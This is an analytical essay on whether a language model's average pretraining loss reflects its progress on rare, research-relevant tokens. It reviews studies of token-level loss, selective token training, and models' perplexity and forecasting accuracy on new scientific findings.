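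The 2,500 most frequent words make up about three-quarters of the text. With a larger vocabulary, models predicted these words better and rare words worse. In one comparison, which used a model with 85 million non-embedding parameters trained on about 30 billion tokens, going from the smallest to the largest vocabulary lowered average loss from 2.99 to 2.94 nats. Loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 10.2 to 11.8 nats, which means the model gave the right word about a fifth as much probability as it did with the smallest vocabulary.

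Kim also reports what fraction of the total loss comes from frequent words. Multiplying this by the average loss splits the average into two parts:

| Comparison | Part from the 2,500 frequent words (nats) | Part from all other words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, larger vocabulary | 2.32 → 2.18 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| 450 million parameters, larger vocabulary | 2.33 → 2.13 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
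| Pythia, 160 million → 1 billion parameters | 2.1 → 1.8 | 2.2 → 0.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion → 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.8 → 0.7 |

In the first two rows, the improvement on frequent words outweighs a considerable decline on everything else. If the insights in a text depended on rare technical words, the model could have become worse at predicting those insights while its average loss improved.

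Standard benchmarks might not have revealed the problem. The models with larger vocabularies also scored better on them, which Kim attributes to the same 2,500 words making up 72% to 78% of the benchmark text. But Kim changed the vocabulary, not the length of training, so the result doesn't mean that predictions of rare words get worse as pretraining goes on.

The last two rows show the effect of model size, which is closer to what people mean when they forecast from falling loss. Kim concludes that larger models, like models with larger vocabularies, improve mainly on frequent words. The results support this only for the step from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, where about 70% of the improvement was on frequent words. Between 160 million and 1 billion, most of the improvement was on other words. These fractions are rough, and the smallest model's loss is high enough to suggest that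 something else was wrong with it. Kim found no sign that making a model larger raised its loss on rare words.

Other training choices can also hurt rare tokens. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a 2024 study by Pinto and colleagues found that weight decay harms rare tokens disproportionately, and that this harm doesn't show up in the average training loss.

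### Moderately hard tokens

A change to training can also have the opposite effect, helping most where prediction requires some reasoning. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew a model's starting parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^−γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For d = 2,048, the usual choice of γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.022, while γ = 1 gives 0.0005.

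Starting with the smaller numbers lowered the final loss. After two adjustments to the network's design, Hang and colleagues estimated that the change had about the same effect as making the model 79% larger. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. The average over eight tests rose from 22.5% to 25.0%.

They then compared the two models token by token on 4 billion tokens of validation text. For each token they calculated

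2(p_small − p_standard) / (p_small + p_standard)

where p_small and p_standard are the probabilities that the two models gave to the right token. Doubling the probability gives 0.67, wherever it started. Most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, and a minority improved a lot.

Next, Hang and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten equal groups by difficulty, measured by the mean of the two models' losses. The gains were largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens, and smaller for the hardest group. They describe the hardest tokens as mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. They say the middle groups contain tokens that require combining information from the context.

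Part of this pattern would appear whatever the cause of the improvement. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can't gain more than 0.11 on this measure, so the easiest groups have almost no room to improve. A token that is very hard for one model and easy for the other has a middling average, so it isn't in the hardest group. The lack of improvement in the hardest group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

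Hang and colleagues also examine one short text, a derivation of the lowest or highest point of a quadratic function. The small-initialization model gave clearly higher probabilities to the derivative, the slope, the condition that the gradient is zero, and the resulting point. This is about as close as any of these pretraining studies comes to following the steps of an argument. However, it is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the derivation appears in so many textbooks that a model could get all four steps right by recall.

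If research-relevant tokens behave like those in the middle groups, a model's progress on them would help lower the average loss. But a novel research step may be as unpredictable as noise to a small model. Its tokens would then be in the hardest group, where gains were smaller, and might move to the middle groups only once models became much better.

### Attempts to label steps of reasoning

None of the studies above marked which tokens carried an insight. Some newer work labels the steps of an argument, but not in a way that shows when a model learns them during pretraining.

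Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, studied fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a pretrained model learns from chosen examples. They collected solutions to the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned four smaller models on each model's solutions.

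The loss on the DeepSeek solutions fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 nats, while the loss on the gpt-oss solutions stayed around 0.6. Yet all four models scored 5 to 21 percentage points higher on average across five mathematics tests after learning from the gpt-oss solutions.

Li and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the source of the difference. The tokens with the highest loss were often words that begin a new step or change direction, such as "Perhaps", "Thus", "Wait" and "compute". In one of the models, training lowered the loss on some of these words from 3.5 to 1.5 nats for the DeepSeek solutions and from 4.1 to 1.8 nats for the gpt-oss solutions. Li and colleagues regard these final values as close. The DeepSeek solutions had a lower average loss mainly because a larger proportion of their tokens were almost perfectly predictable.

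The two averages show how strongly routine tokens can affect an average, even in text made up entirely of worked mathematics. They come from different texts, so they don't show that one model predicts better than another. The labelled words also signal the structure of the argument, and a model can predict that the next word is "Thus" without knowing what conclusion follows.

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) groups tokens by function, including one category for numbers and symbols and another for words that organise the reasoning, such as "first" and "we need to". These categories separate mathematics from wording, but they would not distinguish the insight from the arithmetic in the solution about n³ + 100, because the decisive "−10" would be in the same category as every later mention of "900".

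*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) comes closest to labelling insights. It scores the steps of a computer-checked proof, found by Anthropic's model Claude, that more than two-thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a certain line. The score combines how much of a step an automatic prover can rebuild from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, with how closely the step resembles what is already in the library. A step counts as surprising if the prover can rebuild little of it or if it bears little resemblance to the library's contents.

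By this measure, 2,032 of the 2,399 steps were highly surprising, and they made up 96% of the proof by size. One of them, an inequality that Anthropic's own report singles out as the new idea, scored 3.0. But an inequality that von Neumann proved in 1937 scored 6.2, the highest possible, because nobody had added it to Mathlib. Das and Banerjee acknowledge this and say the 96% is not a count of new ideas. The scores also aren't a language model's losses, so they contain no information about learning times.

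A direct study may now take fairly little work, because Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of a million tokens from their longest run. About 20 of these tokens are research-relevant if the share is 1 in 50,000, and 2,500 are if it is 1 in 400. By the earlier calculation, detecting an improvement of 1 nat would take 36 marked tokens. If experts could match the curves to the original text and mark the decisive steps, they might see whether and when the model learned those steps.

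## What happens when training concentrates on selected tokens

Ordinary pretraining gives every token the same weight, so a token in the decisive step of a proof counts no more than a comma. Developers can change this weighting. If a model trained on only some of the tokens in a text becomes much better at mathematics than one trained on all of them, the chosen tokens must matter more for mathematics than their share of the average loss suggests. Lin and colleagues ran this experiment after sorting tokens by how their loss changed during training. They called the method selective language modeling and the models Rho-1.

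### Excess loss

The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text, using ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. For every token in a batch of the main training text, calculate the excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model.
3. Rank the tokens in the batch by excess loss, and update the model on the average loss of the top k% only.

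Lin and colleagues set k, the percentage of tokens that count towards the loss, to 60 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and to 70 for one with 7 billion. The other tokens still serve as context.

The conference version of the paper, *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the idea with a sentence about a farm that has 35 hens and 12 pigs, 47 animals in all. A timestamp and a username have ended up in the middle of it. Here are four tokens from that sentence with made-up losses, counting the timestamp as one token and keeping the top half:

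| Token | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no |
| the timestamp | 9.0 | 9.1 | −0.1 | no |
| pigs | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 47 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | yes |

Ordinary training would use the average of all four losses, 3.98 nats, and more than half of that comes from the timestamp. Selective training uses the average of the last two, 3.25 nats, which raises the weight of "47" from one-quarter to one-half. The excess loss is small for "and", which both models predict well, and for the timestamp, which neither model can predict. It is large for "47" because the reference model has learned from clean word problems to add the two numbers, and the model being trained hasn't yet.

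### Results

For mathematics, the main training text was OpenWebMath, about 14 billion tokens from web pages. The reference text was 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic and hand-picked mathematics. Lin and colleagues took two existing models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and trained two versions of each on another 15 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with token selection. They then tested the models with a few solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot").

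| Score (%) | 1.1B, all tokens | 1.1B, selected | 7B, all tokens | 7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests, few-shot | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K (school problems), few-shot | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH (competition problems), few-shot | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | 38.4 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

Before the extra training, the smaller model averaged 13.4% and the larger one 52.0%. Ordinary training on these web pages raised the smaller model's average by 8 points, and selective training raised it by 25.

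The paper counts only the selected tokens as training tokens. For the smaller model, that is 9 billion, 40% fewer than in ordinary training. The model still processes all 15 billion tokens, so the computing power needed does not fall by 40%.

Most of the advantage on MATH disappeared after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 69,000 worked solutions, which combine reasoning with short computer programs. The smaller model's lead shrank from 11.6 points to 2.2, and the larger one's from 8.8 to 3.4. Selective training had probably taught these models, in part, how to set out a solution, which the other models could learn quickly from the worked examples.

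In a broader experiment, TinyLlama was trained on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The reference text was 1.9 billion tokens from open collections, mostly instructions with answers. Training on selected tokens raised the average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points compared with ordinary training. The GSM8K score rose by 28 points, and the average gain on the other 14 tests was 5.3 points. The gain on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, was 0.2 points.

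### How much comes from the reference text

The comparison isn't entirely fair to ordinary training, because only the selectively trained model benefits, through the scores, from the 0.5 billion tokens of reference text. A better control would have added the same text to the ordinary training data.

The reference text also resembles the GSM8K and MATH tests. Its synthetic part drew on MetaMath, a collection of problems that a GPT model rewrote from the tests' training questions. The tokens that a reference model trained on this text predicts well are likely to be the ones that help with those tests.

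Lin and colleagues ran a control without curated text. They trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself and kept the tokens on which it had low loss, low entropy or both. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.) The best version raised the average score on six tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, compared with 44.1% on the same tests when the reference model was trained on curated text. Lin and colleagues also scored tokens differently in the two experiments, so the results aren't perfectly comparable, but most of the gain seems to depend on a reference model trained on text that resembles the target.

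The control also shows that keeping too few tokens can hurt performance. Keeping only half the tokens, selected by loss alone or entropy alone, produced models that scored slightly worse than those from ordinary training.

A weak reference model helps much less. When Lin and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model to score tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average score rose by only about one point. They didn't test larger models, and they suggest that very large ones may learn to concentrate on useful text without this method.

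### Loss on selected and unselected tokens

Lin and colleagues tracked the loss on selected and unselected tokens separately for the first 4 billion tokens of training. The loss on selected tokens fell further with selective training than with ordinary training. The loss on MetaMath also fell further, though partly because the reference text came from the same source. The loss on unselected tokens rose considerably.

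The average loss over the whole text probably rose, while the model got much better at mathematics. The chart of selected-token loss runs from 0.98 to 1.10 nats, so that loss fell by at most 0.12. If 60% of tokens are selected, a rise of 0.18 nats on the other 40% would cancel out that fall. The chart for unselected tokens covers a much wider range, from 2.5 to 4.1 nats, so their loss probably rose by more than 0.18.

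Anyone choosing between the two 1.1-billion-parameter models by their average loss on OpenWebMath would then have picked the one that scored 21.6% over the one that scored 38.1%. This is quite strong evidence that average loss can fail as an indicator when models differ in how they were trained. We can't infer from it how well average loss works among models trained the usual way.

Loss on the selected tokens was a better guide to accuracy. At five checkpoints between 2 and 14 billion tokens, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was higher when loss on the selected tokens was lower. Accuracy was also higher when loss on the unselected tokens was higher, and Lin and colleagues concluded that learning those tokens may harm performance. But all five checkpoints come from one run, in which accuracy rose steadily, so anything else that changed steadily during the run would also correlate with accuracy,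 whether or not it affected it.

### Are the selected tokens insights?

Most of the selected tokens were closely related to mathematics, even though the web pages about mathematics that they came from also contain a lot of other material. In one forum thread shown in the paper, for example, usernames, follower counts and advertisements for test preparation surround the solutions to an exam problem.

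The selection also shifted during training. Tokens selected late had been easier for the model earlier in training. Perhaps leaving a token out lets its loss rise until its excess loss is high enough for it to be selected again.

These results show that tokens differ in their value for a particular ability and that an equally weighted average hides the difference, but not that the valuable tokens are insights. Keeping 60% of the tokens multiplies the weight of each remaining token by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. If 1 token in 50,000 is research-relevant and the method keeps every one of them, their share rises to 1 in 30,000. Such a small change seems unlikely to add 16.5 points to a model's average score. The gain more likely came from removing forum clutter and concentrating training on ordinary mathematical steps.

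Excess loss is also badly suited to finding insights. In the competition solution about n³ + 100, the decisive token was "−10". If both models give it a probability of 1%, each has a loss of 4.6 nats, so the excess loss is zero and the method would discard "−10" along with the timestamp. The method can select an insight only if the reference model can already predict it, and no existing reference model can predict discoveries that haven't been made yet.

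The test scores are consistent with this interpretation. The smaller model's largest gain was 32 points, on MAWPS, a collection of school word problems. It gained only 1.7 points on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The selected tokens were useful for problems like those in the reference text. The method would have selected different tokens from the same pages if the reference model had been trained on chemistry papers.

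### Later experiments

The results have been less impressive when other researchers used the method as a baseline for their own. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a mixture of web text, books, papers and code. They measured how much computing power each method needed to bring a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 2.60 nats:

| Method | Compute compared with ordinary training |
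|---|---|
| ESLM, selecting sequences and then tokens | −16% |
| ESLM, selecting sequences only | −15% |
| ESLM, selecting tokens only | −2% |
| Rho-1's excess loss | +12% |
| Random selection | +298% |

The figure for excess loss includes the compute used to run the reference model. If the reference model is as large as the one in training, this adds roughly a third to the compute for each step, more than enough to explain the extra 12%. The method also didn't improve test scores for a given amount of compute. Across three model sizes and two data mixtures, the average score was higher than with ordinary training in three cases and lower in the other three, and never differed by more than 0.6 points.

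Bal and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-2 checkpoint as the reference model, so their result isn't a real failure to replicate the main one. They said that training a high-quality reference model was the method's main bottleneck. Their experiment is closer to Lin and colleagues' control without curated text, where the gain was two or three points. Together, the two experiments suggest that selecting tokens by excess loss helps little unless the reference model has learned from better text.

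The random-selection result is odd. Dropping a tenth of the tokens at random, for instance, shouldn't bias training and should make it only slightly less efficient. Either this baseline dropped far more than a tenth, or something else went wrong with it.

ESLM discards the most predictable tokens, which is almost the opposite of Lin and colleagues' control, where the discarded tokens are those a reference model finds unpredictable. It first runs a small part of the model on each sequence and drops the easiest sequences. Within the remaining sequences, it trains only on the tokens with the highest loss or entropy, typically the top 80% to 95%.

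Selecting tokens by loss picked technical terms such as "alkanes" and "aminated", while selecting by entropy also picked many commas, full stops and words like "the" and "with", at points where the sentence could have continued in several ways. Both methods favored names and foreign words, and neither selected reasoning in particular.

High-loss tokens can also be errors, so a method that selects high-loss tokens will select some errors too. When Bal and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of the target tokens with random ones, ESLM's saving was only between 5% and 6%.

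Fine-tuning gives another mixed result. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compared several ways of choosing tokens when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta:

| Tokens used for fine-tuning | MATH (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 | 45.5 |
| All | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| Selected by excess loss | 14.7 | 44.9 |
| Selected at random | 11.3 | 45.3 |

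Excess loss found more useful tokens than random selection did, but training on all tokens gave the best MATH score. The general scores suggest that the model forgets less when it trains on fewer tokens, regardless of which ones. *ssToken* (2025), which proposes another selection method for fine-tuning, however, credits reference models with substantial gains over training on all tokens, though it also calls for more practical approaches.

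### Choosing whole samples by learning time

Wang and colleagues used the learning times of individual tokens to decide what a model should train on next. They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated when it learned each of 1 billion tokens. They then ranked pieces of training text by the fraction of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800.

Next, they went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. Validation loss fell about 11% faster than with the original mixture. In a second experiment, they predicted how much the loss on each sample would fall at each stage of training, and kept adjusting the mixture to favor the samples with the largest predicted falls. Over 5 billion tokens, this made training about 12% faster.

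They changed the weights of whole samples because a language model can't predict a token without processing everything before it. If "helium" is the 2,000th token in a paper, training on it means running the model over the first 1,999 tokens too. Ignoring the loss on those tokens saves little of that work, whereas dropping the entire sample saves all of it. This probably helps explain why ESLM saved 15% by selecting sequences but only 2% by selecting tokens.

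However, selecting whole samples is a coarse way to target insights. One decisive token hardly changes a sample's rank or a paper's average learning time. The method favors text in which many tokens are about to become easier to predict, because that lowers average loss quickly.

### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

Some post-training methods also concentrate on selected tokens. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes solutions to problems, and training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that reach the right answer. Most of these tokens are easy to predict from the text before them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that this training is effective because of a minority of high-entropy tokens, where the model is less certain what to write next.

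The entropy at a position is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If four values are equally likely, H is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is only 0.06.

In the solution about n³ + 100, entropy would probably be high just after "We evaluate n³ + 100 at n =", where a model might try several values, and close to zero in the middle of copying "900". An update that concentrates on high-entropy positions therefore affects the choice of method more than the routine steps that follow. But entropy is also high where "So" and "Thus" would work equally well, so a high-entropy token may be just a choice between synonyms rather than a turning point in the argument.

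Entropy fits the idea of a decisive step better than excess loss does, because it doesn't depend on a reference model that can already predict the answer. But this result is weak evidence about average pretraining loss, because the model writes these tokens itself and the training rewards correct answers instead of accurate predictions of human text. A model could get much better at choosing a value for n without getting better at predicting the next word on a web page.

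### Reasoning before prediction

In pretraining, a model normally predicts each token without generating any reasoning first. In reinforcement pre-training, proposed in 2025, it reasons before predicting hard tokens. *REER-PT* (2026) adds reverse-engineered reasoning to the training text, using perplexity as a guide.

Such methods could help to distinguish high-loss tokens that a model can predict by reasoning from those that reasoning barely helps it predict. For example, suppose a model sees the version of the competition problem that has only the question and the answer, "890". If it gives "890" a probability of 1% immediately and 90% after working through the problem, reasoning reduces the loss from 4.6 to 0.1 nats. Even long reasoning would barely reduce the loss on a forum user's surname.

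The 4.5 nats were always reducible, because the problem determines the answer. Reasoning gives the model more computation to use the information in the problem, but adds none.

One reasoning attempt isn't enough to measure this properly, since attempts differ. Suppose the model gives "890" a probability of 98% after one attempt and 2% after another. The average probability is 50%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69 nats. Averaging the two losses instead would give 1.97 nats and make reasoning look much less useful.

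Even large improvements of this kind would barely affect average loss if they were limited to research-relevant tokens. Reasoning might also improve the prediction of many routine tokens, such as the results of sums, and together those improvements could lower average loss more.

The main argument for reasoning only about hard tokens is that it takes less compute. If each prediction takes 500 tokens of reasoning, reasoning about every token in a text produces 500 times as many tokens as the text contains, while reasoning about one token in a hundred produces five times as many. But if developers choose the hard tokens by loss or entropy, some of the reasoning will be about surnames and punctuation.

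Researchers could also identify candidates for research-relevant tokens by comparing the loss on each token with and without reasoning, and marking those where reasoning lowers it substantially. Experts would still have to sort through the candidates, because many would be routine calculations. The method would also miss any step that was too hard for the model, because failed reasoning would leave the loss high, as it is for an unpredictable token such as a surname.

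## How surprising models find real scientific findings

Nobody seems to have marked the decisive tokens in new papers and measured a model's loss on them. The closest studies either measure loss on whole abstracts or compare the loss on real and false findings.

### The perplexity of abstracts

In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) calculated the perplexity of about two million abstracts. A perplexity of 9 corresponds to an average loss of 2.2 nats per token. They used only papers released after a model's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised them. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, this left 1.78 million papers in the natural and social sciences.

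| Papers | Mean perplexity (Llama-3-8B) | Approximate loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated as surprising by 11 scientists | 13.20 | 2.58 |
| Nominated as unsurprising by the same scientists | 9.63 | 2.26 |
| Mentioned in *Nature*'s 10 for 2024 | 12.25 | 2.51 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*, fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 | 2.50 |
| *Physics World*, breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 | 2.40 |
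| Retracted papers | 11.99 | 2.48 |
| Original research | 9.15 | 2.21 |
| Review articles | 8.97 | 2.19 |

The breakthrough papers, of which there were only 33, had higher perplexity than average under all four models that scored them. Retracted papers also had higher perplexity than average, so high perplexity doesn't distinguish important discoveries from retracted work.

The gap between original research and reviews is tiny, and it reverses for one model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, with 11.49 for research and 13.32 for reviews. But the overall mean reported for that model is 10.42, lower than both, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

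Zhang and Evans also found that papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and least prestigious journals. Each additional nat of loss multiplied the odds of being in a top-5% journal by at least 1.72 and in a bottom-5% journal by at least 1.65 (assuming natural logarithms). These effects remained after controls for field, month and abstract length. But a nat is a big difference, since the two groups that the scientists nominated are only 0.32 nats apart. A 0.32-nat difference would raise the odds of being in a top journal by about 19%. The correlation between perplexity and conference reviewers' ratings was as low as 0.03.

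It's unclear how much of this is due to the findings themselves. To check whether style mattered, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, which they consider marginal. However, the *Physics World* papers average about the 75th percentile, which in a bell-shaped distribution would be only two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean.

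Their example is an abstract about glass that proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million, which is a loss of 13.1 nats. In a 250-token abstract, that one token would raise the average loss by 0.05 nats, more than twice the gap between original research and reviews. But the token is part of a method's oddly phrased name, so its loss is very weak evidence of whether the result was surprising.

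### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) controls for most of the wording by comparing two versions of the same abstract. Neuroscientists altered the results in abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, changing as few words as possible, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods the same. The version with the lower perplexity counted as a model's answer, while human experts read both versions and chose one.

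On 200 such pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4% and 171 experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from experts in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised their average to 66.2%.

If both versions have T tokens, the difference in average loss between them is

(1/T) Σ (loss on token i in the altered version − loss on token i in the real one)

Every token before the first change has the same context in both versions, so its loss cancels exactly. Suppose the versions differ by only one word in a 250-token abstract, and a model gives "decreases" a probability of 60% and "increases" 30%. The losses on that word are 0.51 and 1.20 nats, so the averages differ by 0.0028 nats. That is enough to decide between two versions of the same abstract, but it would be far too small for comparing different abstracts, because the surprising and unsurprising papers in the table differ by over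 a hundred times as much.

The cancellation isn't perfect, because later words can fit one version better than the other. A model might therefore detect a careless edit without being able to predict the experiment's result. Luo and colleagues warned their editors to change later references to the result as well, such as "this decrease". Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can favor a longer version. An altered abstract with 253 tokens and a total loss of 578 nats has a lower perplexity than a real one with 250 tokens and 575 nats, even though the model assigns the altered text a probability 20 times lower. Edits of one or two words should rarely cause this.

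### Was it memorization?

In one of several checks for memorisation, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program, zlib, could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but has very low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But for models with known training data, scientific papers scored much the same whether or not they were in that data, so the check would probably miss a paper that appeared only once in a model's training data.

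Accuracy was also no higher for abstracts from early 2023 than for later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, a 2024 follow-up, provides the strongest check. It trained small versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers alone, and these models did as well as the experts. Memorization can't explain this result because the training text excluded the test abstracts.

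That result also makes BrainBench look less like a test of research ability, because a GPT-2 trained only on neuroscience papers can't do neuroscience. It must have learned which results tend to go with which methods. These patterns involve the whole abstract, though, since accuracy dropped sharply when Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences with the altered results.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same kind of text in reverse, and they did well on BrainBench too. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and found that forward and backward models scored about equally, with larger models doing better in both directions. This is less strange than it sounds. The probability of an abstract can be split up in either order:

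ln P(methods) + ln P(result | methods) = ln P(result) + ln P(methods | result)

A perfect predictor would get the same total both ways. BrainBench therefore tests whether a result fits the rest of the abstract, which is a little easier than predicting the result from the methods before anyone has written a conclusion.

There seem to be no published BrainBench scores for today's leading models. Most of them are closed, and the test needs the probability of every token.

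### What foreseeing the result is worth

The BrainBench scores allow a rough estimate of the contribution to average loss. A model that always gives the version it picks a probability of 81.4%, and is right that often, has an average loss of 0.48 nats on the choice between the two versions. At the experts' accuracy of 63.4%, the loss would be 0.66 nats. The difference is 0.18 nats per abstract, or 0.0007 nats per token if an abstract has 250 tokens.

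So a model that predicts neuroscience results much better than neuroscientists do lowers its loss by less than a thousandth of a nat per token, and only on neuroscience abstracts. If such text were 1% of a validation set, the average loss would fall by 0.000007 nats. The real reduction is somewhat larger because the models' confidence varies from pair to pair. But even perfect prediction can't reduce the loss by more than 0.69 nats per pair, which is the loss from guessing at random between two options.

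Luo and colleagues further trained Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience journals. The perplexity of the real abstracts shifted considerably, but accuracy on BrainBench rose by only 3%. Most of the change in loss presumably came from the model getting used to how neuroscientists write.

### Reducible and irreducible surprise

A high loss on a finding may be reducible, because a better reasoner would have predicted the finding, or irreducible, because it depended on facts that weren't in any text.

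Take the sentence "The largest number that divides p² − 1 for every prime p above 3 is 24", and suppose that a model gives "24" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9 nats. The premises settle the answer:

1. p² − 1 equals (p − 1)(p + 1). These are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4, and 8 divides the product.
2. One of the three numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3. It can't be p, so 3 divides the product as well.
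3. For p = 5 the product is exactly 24, so no larger number can work.

A perfect reasoner would be certain of "24", and all 3.9 nats are reducible.

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure by 7 mmHg", and the best possible forecast from the published literature is that the figure is equally likely to be any whole number from 4 to 11. Even a model that makes this forecast has a loss of ln 8, or 2.1 nats, on "7". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 40 has a loss of ln 40, or 3.7 nats. It can reduce its loss by 1.6 nats by learning more pharmacology, but the other 2.1 nats are irreducible until somebody runs the trial.

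A model's loss on a brilliant deduction is at first almost equal to its loss on an unexpected measurement, and the values don't show which loss a better model could eliminate. A paper with high perplexity could contain either one.

A model can also reduce its loss without reasoning. Luo and colleagues suspected that predictions in neuroscience combine many noisy signals from different subfields. If so, wide reading would help, but step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much. They expected their pattern-based method to work less well in mathematics, where results depend on logical deduction.

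### How much of the surprise is reducible?

The best evidence on this question comes from forecasting tests, which measure accuracy instead of loss. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and human experts could predict the outcomes of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got 14% to 26% right, and the experts got about 20%.

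The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Since they were right only a fifth of the time overall, the predictable outcomes must have been a minority. Much of the surprise in the other outcomes may well be irreducible, though a better forecaster might find them more predictable than these experts did.

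The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. Background knowledge chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points, so at least a little of the models' surprise was reducible.

Choosing between two outcomes can be much easier than predicting one from scratch. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. After fine-tuning, it was right 77% of the time. Before fine-tuning, it scored 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Descriptions of the ideas alone were therefore enough to remove a fair amount of the uncertainty about which would score higher.

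*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. Given four options, GPT-5.4 correctly picked the method behind an advance 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the scientists had done. It did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. Letting models search for older publications improved the forecasts, so some errors came from missing knowledge, but substantial errors remained.

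The difference between picking a method and proposing one also matters for BrainBench. A model passes a BrainBench item if it assigns the real result a probability of 0.2% and the false one 0.1%, even though its loss on the real result is 6.2 nats. Comparing the two versions shows which result is more likely under the model, but not how likely the real result is.

### The cost of an idea

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured the missing quantity, which is how much information a model needs before it arrives at a new idea. The method resembles the game Twenty Questions:

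1. The model asks a multiple-choice question about an unseen paper, such as which field it belongs to, and gives a probability for each answer.
2. A second model that has a summary of the paper picks the right answer. If that answer had probability p, the first model pays −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 30% costs 1.74 bits.
3. This continues until the first model proposes an idea that a third model judges to be essentially the same as the paper's.

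Wen and colleagues applied this to 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after checking that none of the tested models could recall a paper from its title. They also measured GLM 5.3's ordinary loss on the summaries. GLM 5.3 was the only one of the five models with public weights.

| What GLM 5.3 had to produce | Median cost (bits) |
|---|---|
| The general direction of the research | 59.9 |
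| The central idea | 102.4 |
| The summary, word for word | 1,147.1 |

The idea accounts for roughly 9% of the information in a short summary that covers little else, and the rest is wording and detail. The share in a full paper would be far smaller. The stronger closed models needed fewer bits, with a median of 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. All of these bit counts are upper limits, because better questions would lower them.

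Some of the loss is surely irreducible, because the researchers could have worked on something else, and no amount of reasoning would reveal which of many good ideas they chose. Wen and colleagues similarly say that a high loss doesn't mean a model can't come up with good ideas of its own.

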